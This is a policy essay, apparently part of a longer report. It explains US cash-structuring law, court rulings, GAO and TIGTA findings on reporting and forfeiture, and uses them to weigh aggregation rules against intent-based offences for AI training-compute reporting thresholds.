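A bunching test needs many firms, but American banks look for the same pattern in a single customer's deposits. They must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury, and a customer who deposits $9,500 in cash several days in a row attracts suspicion for staying just below the line. Splitting a payment to avoid the report, known as structuring, is a crime even when the money was obtained legally. The United States therefore has about forty years of experience punishing people for trying to stay under a reporting threshold.

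### One line and a day's total

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 called for reports that would help law enforcement but named no amount, and the Treasury set the threshold at $10,000 in 1972. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, explains that the amount alone triggers a report, whether or not the bank suspects anything. In the report, the bank identifies the person who handled the cash, anyone that person was acting for, and the account. Casinos and money-transfer firms must file these reports too.

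In 1987 the Treasury added an aggregation rule. Suppose a customer splits $19,000 in cash into two deposits of $9,500. If both go to branches of one bank on the same day, and the bank knows they are for the same person, it must add them together and report $19,000. If the customer deposits one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, or uses two banks, neither deposit requires a report.

Banks find even this short rule hard to apply, because they can't tell whether someone who deposits $3,000 in the morning will return with $8,000 in the afternoon. One large bank records who brought the cash starting at $500, while three others do so only above $10,000. Another bank had seen reports that listed more than 750 people and businesses. Investigators told GAO that reports this large can mix unrelated transactions, which makes the money harder to trace.

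The exemptions have helped less than Congress intended. Banks may stop reporting cash transactions by other banks, government bodies, listed companies and some regular business customers. An unlisted business qualifies only if activities such as gambling, selling cars or transferring money bring in no more than half of its revenue, and the bank must review this every year. Large banks told GAO that they rarely use the exemptions, because claiming one takes more time and carries more legal risk than filing the reports.

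### How splitting became a crime

An 1862 US law required a two-cent stamp on cheques for $20 or more. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) cites an 1873 opinion that someone who paid a $20 debt with two $10 cheques had lawfully avoided the stamp duty. Several federal appeals courts later took a similar view of splitting cash transactions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, a guide for prosecutors. Their rulings made it difficult to prosecute people who laundered drug money by converting it in small amounts.

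Congress made structuring, or splitting transactions to avoid a report, an offence in October 1986. In a Senate report's example, someone who uses $18,000 in cash to buy two $9,000 cashier's cheques, at two banks or on two days, would be liable if the aim was to prevent a report. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* now sets a maximum of five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. The Treasury can also order businesses in a particular area to report at a different amount, which makes the line harder to predict for anyone trying to stay below it.

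The courts then had to decide how much a person must know to be guilty. In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 from playing blackjack. When he returned with $100,000 in cash, the casino told him it would have to report any cash payment above $10,000. It lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks, where he bought cashier's cheques for $9,500 each and used them to pay off $76,000 of the debt. When one bank told him that buying two cheques at once would require a report, he cancelled the purchase.

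Ratzlaf admitted splitting the money to avoid the reports, but argued that the government also had to prove he knew that splitting it was illegal. The Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four, because the penalty at the time applied only to someone "willfully violating" the law. The majority noted that people may split cash for reasons other than hiding a crime, such as fearing that a report will attract burglars or wanting to hide wealth from a former spouse. The dissenters replied that anyone who splits payments to avoid a report knows that the law regulates large cash transactions.

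Prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators had not collected evidence that the suspects knew splitting transactions was illegal. In September 1994 Congress gave the offence its own penalty clause without the word "willfully". Prosecutors must now prove that a person split transactions, knew that the bank had to report cash above $10,000, and intended to prevent that report. They don't have to prove that the money came from crime or that the person knew splitting transactions was illegal.

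### Twenty million reports a year

Financial institutions filed about 167 million cash reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. According to GAO, law enforcement agencies accessed 5.4% of them through the Treasury's portal during that time. This is only a rough measure of use, because an investigator can download 5,000 reports without reading them or read a summary without opening the report, and some agencies search copies on their own systems.

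In GAO's survey, an estimated 91% of agencies called the reports important to their work. But an estimated 64% could have worked about as efficiently with the separate reports that banks must file on suspicious transactions.

The Treasury's cost estimate works out to about $3.40 a report. Some banks accepted that figure, but others put the cost between $10 and $81. The 20.9 million reports filed in 2023 would have cost about $71 million at the Treasury's figure and $209 million at $10 each.

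Banks file many of these reports only because the threshold has not risen with inflation. The $10,000 threshold, which the Treasury set in 1972, would be about $72,880 in 2023 dollars. If the Treasury had adjusted it for inflation, banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports in every year since 2014. Even a $20,000 threshold would have eliminated 65% of the reports filed in 2023.

Most law enforcement agencies still want to keep the $10,000 threshold, and an estimated 76% told GAO that raising it would hurt their ability to fight crime. Homeland Security investigators said a higher threshold could make it harder to prove, in structuring cases, that a suspect knew about it.

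Adjusting the $10,000 threshold for inflation would be simpler than adjusting one for compute, because cheaper chips bring more developers above a compute threshold and better training methods let capable models stay below it.

Banks must also report customers they suspect of structuring, which means splitting cash transactions to avoid the $10,000 report, and describe the behaviour in writing. They recorded more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. Splitting a deposit may therefore lead the bank to file a report that is more damaging to the customer than the routine one.

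Those numbers weaken the argument that nobody will bother to game a light duty. A cash report takes the customer a few minutes at most, but the customer also loses almost nothing by splitting, because two deposits of $9,500 are worth as much as one of $19,000. A developer may lose just as little by splitting a training run, so even a light reporting duty could be worth escaping if the law doesn't add the runs together, especially for a developer that wants to keep its plans secret.

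### Seizures of lawful money

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) often enforced the structuring law through civil forfeiture, which lets the government take property without convicting its owner. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a review by TIGTA, the inspector general for the IRS, examined a random sample of these cases from fiscal years 2012 to 2014. In 252 of the 278 cases where auditors could classify the money (91%), they found no evidence that it came from a crime or was involved in any crime other than structuring. The IRS had established tax violations in 21 of those 252 cases, and the government kept $17.1 million in the other 231.

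Some of this money may have been unlawful despite the lack of evidence, and TIGTA acknowledged that some deposit patterns might indicate tax avoidance. Many owners had also broken the structuring law. In 141 of the 229 interviews that TIGTA reviewed, the owner both knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted keeping amounts below $10,000.

IRS agents usually based a seizure on the pattern of transactions. Of 235 sets of documents supporting seizures, 209 listed amounts between $9,000 and $10,000. But 68 also listed amounts above $10,000, which suggests those customers weren't always trying to avoid a report. Agents conducted 210 of the 229 interviews after taking the money, so the judges who approved the seizures had not heard the owners' explanations. Some owners said their insurance limited how much cash they could carry. TIGTA found reasonable explanations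 of this kind in 54 cases, but evidence that the agent had considered or checked them in only 11.

Structuring cases attracted enforcers because bank records supplied most of the evidence. Some prosecutors' offices encouraged "quick hit" seizures followed by a negotiated settlement, and other agencies that helped could receive a share of the money. By September 2015, those agencies had been allotted $25.3 million of the $57.5 million forfeited from seizures in the previous four years. Glaeser and Shleifer's model predicts that enforcers will favour cases that are easy to prove. That preference probably drew them towards shops and restaurants with regular deposits and away from criminals who were harder to investigate.

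In October 2014 the IRS stopped pursuing forfeiture of lawful money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. The number of structuring investigations with civil seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in fiscal year 2015. Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* reports that Richard Weber, who led the IRS's criminal investigators, replied to the review that the law did not distinguish between legal and illegal money. He was right about the offence, which covered a shopkeeper avoiding paperwork as well as a drug dealer hiding profits. Before the policy changed, the shopkeeper had to rely on officials choosing not to enforce the law.

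### Adding runs together or proving intent

Legislators could respond to split training runs with an aggregation rule, an offence based on intent, or both. Suppose a reporting duty starts at 10^26 operations. A developer trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations. Three months later it resumes training from that model's parameters and uses another 6 × 10^25. Neither run crosses the threshold, but the total is 1.3 × 10^26.

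Under an aggregation rule, the authority would have to prove how much compute each run used and that the second run continued from the first. The developer's reasons for splitting the work wouldn't matter. Under an offence modelled on structuring, the authority would have to prove that the developer divided a single planned run, knew about the threshold, and intended to avoid the duty.

An authority could easily prove that a company with a legal department knew about the reporting duty. Proving that the company split a training run to avoid reporting would be harder, because a developer might also pause to test the model, wait for chips or raise money. The best evidence would be an early budget for the full 1.3 × 10^26 operations, or an e-mail proposing the split. If the law required a "willful" violation, as the cash law did before 1994, the authority would also have to prove that the developer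 knew splitting was illegal.

The table shows how both approaches would treat this pair of runs and two variations with the same compute figures, assuming the aggregation rule covers only continued training and the offence covers any split made to avoid the duty.

| Facts | Aggregation rule | Offence based on intent |
|---|---|---|
| The developer planned the second run only after the first model disappointed | Must report 1.3 × 10^26 | No offence |
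| An e-mail shows that the developer divided one planned run to avoid the duty | Must report 1.3 × 10^26 | Offence |
| To avoid the duty, the developer replaced one planned run with two, and the second trains a new model on the first one's outputs | No report | Offence |

Aggregation should work better for models than for cash. Nothing about a banknote links it to an earlier deposit, so the Treasury had to choose an arbitrary period, one day, over which to add deposits together. A second training run that starts from the first model's parameters is directly linked to that model, however long the developer waits. If the authority could obtain saved copies of the parameters, they would usually reveal the link.

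None of the AI provisions examined in earlier sections creates an offence like structuring. The EU rules, California's SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER Act all add later training to a model's total, regardless of the developer's intent. Another clause or bill could still create one, and a developer that concealed a total it had to report could face penalties for the concealment.

An offence would help most where counting compute fails, such as in distillation or when training is divided between companies whose compute the law doesn't combine. It would also restore the expected penalty, which is close to zero in pure avoidance. But the fine might have to be large. If the authority could prove intent only a fifth as often as it could prove the compute total, the fine would have to be five times as high to deter a developer equally.

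The IRS seizures show the danger of inferring intent from amounts just below a threshold. A developer may stop at 9.5 × 10^25 operations because it ran out of money or chose to build a smaller model. A law could require evidence of a larger original plan and let the developer respond before any penalty. It could also count split training runs as one whenever the main purpose was avoidance, without making the splitting a crime. The developer would then have to file the report it had tried to avoid, and a mistaken finding would do much less damage than seizing a shop's bank account.
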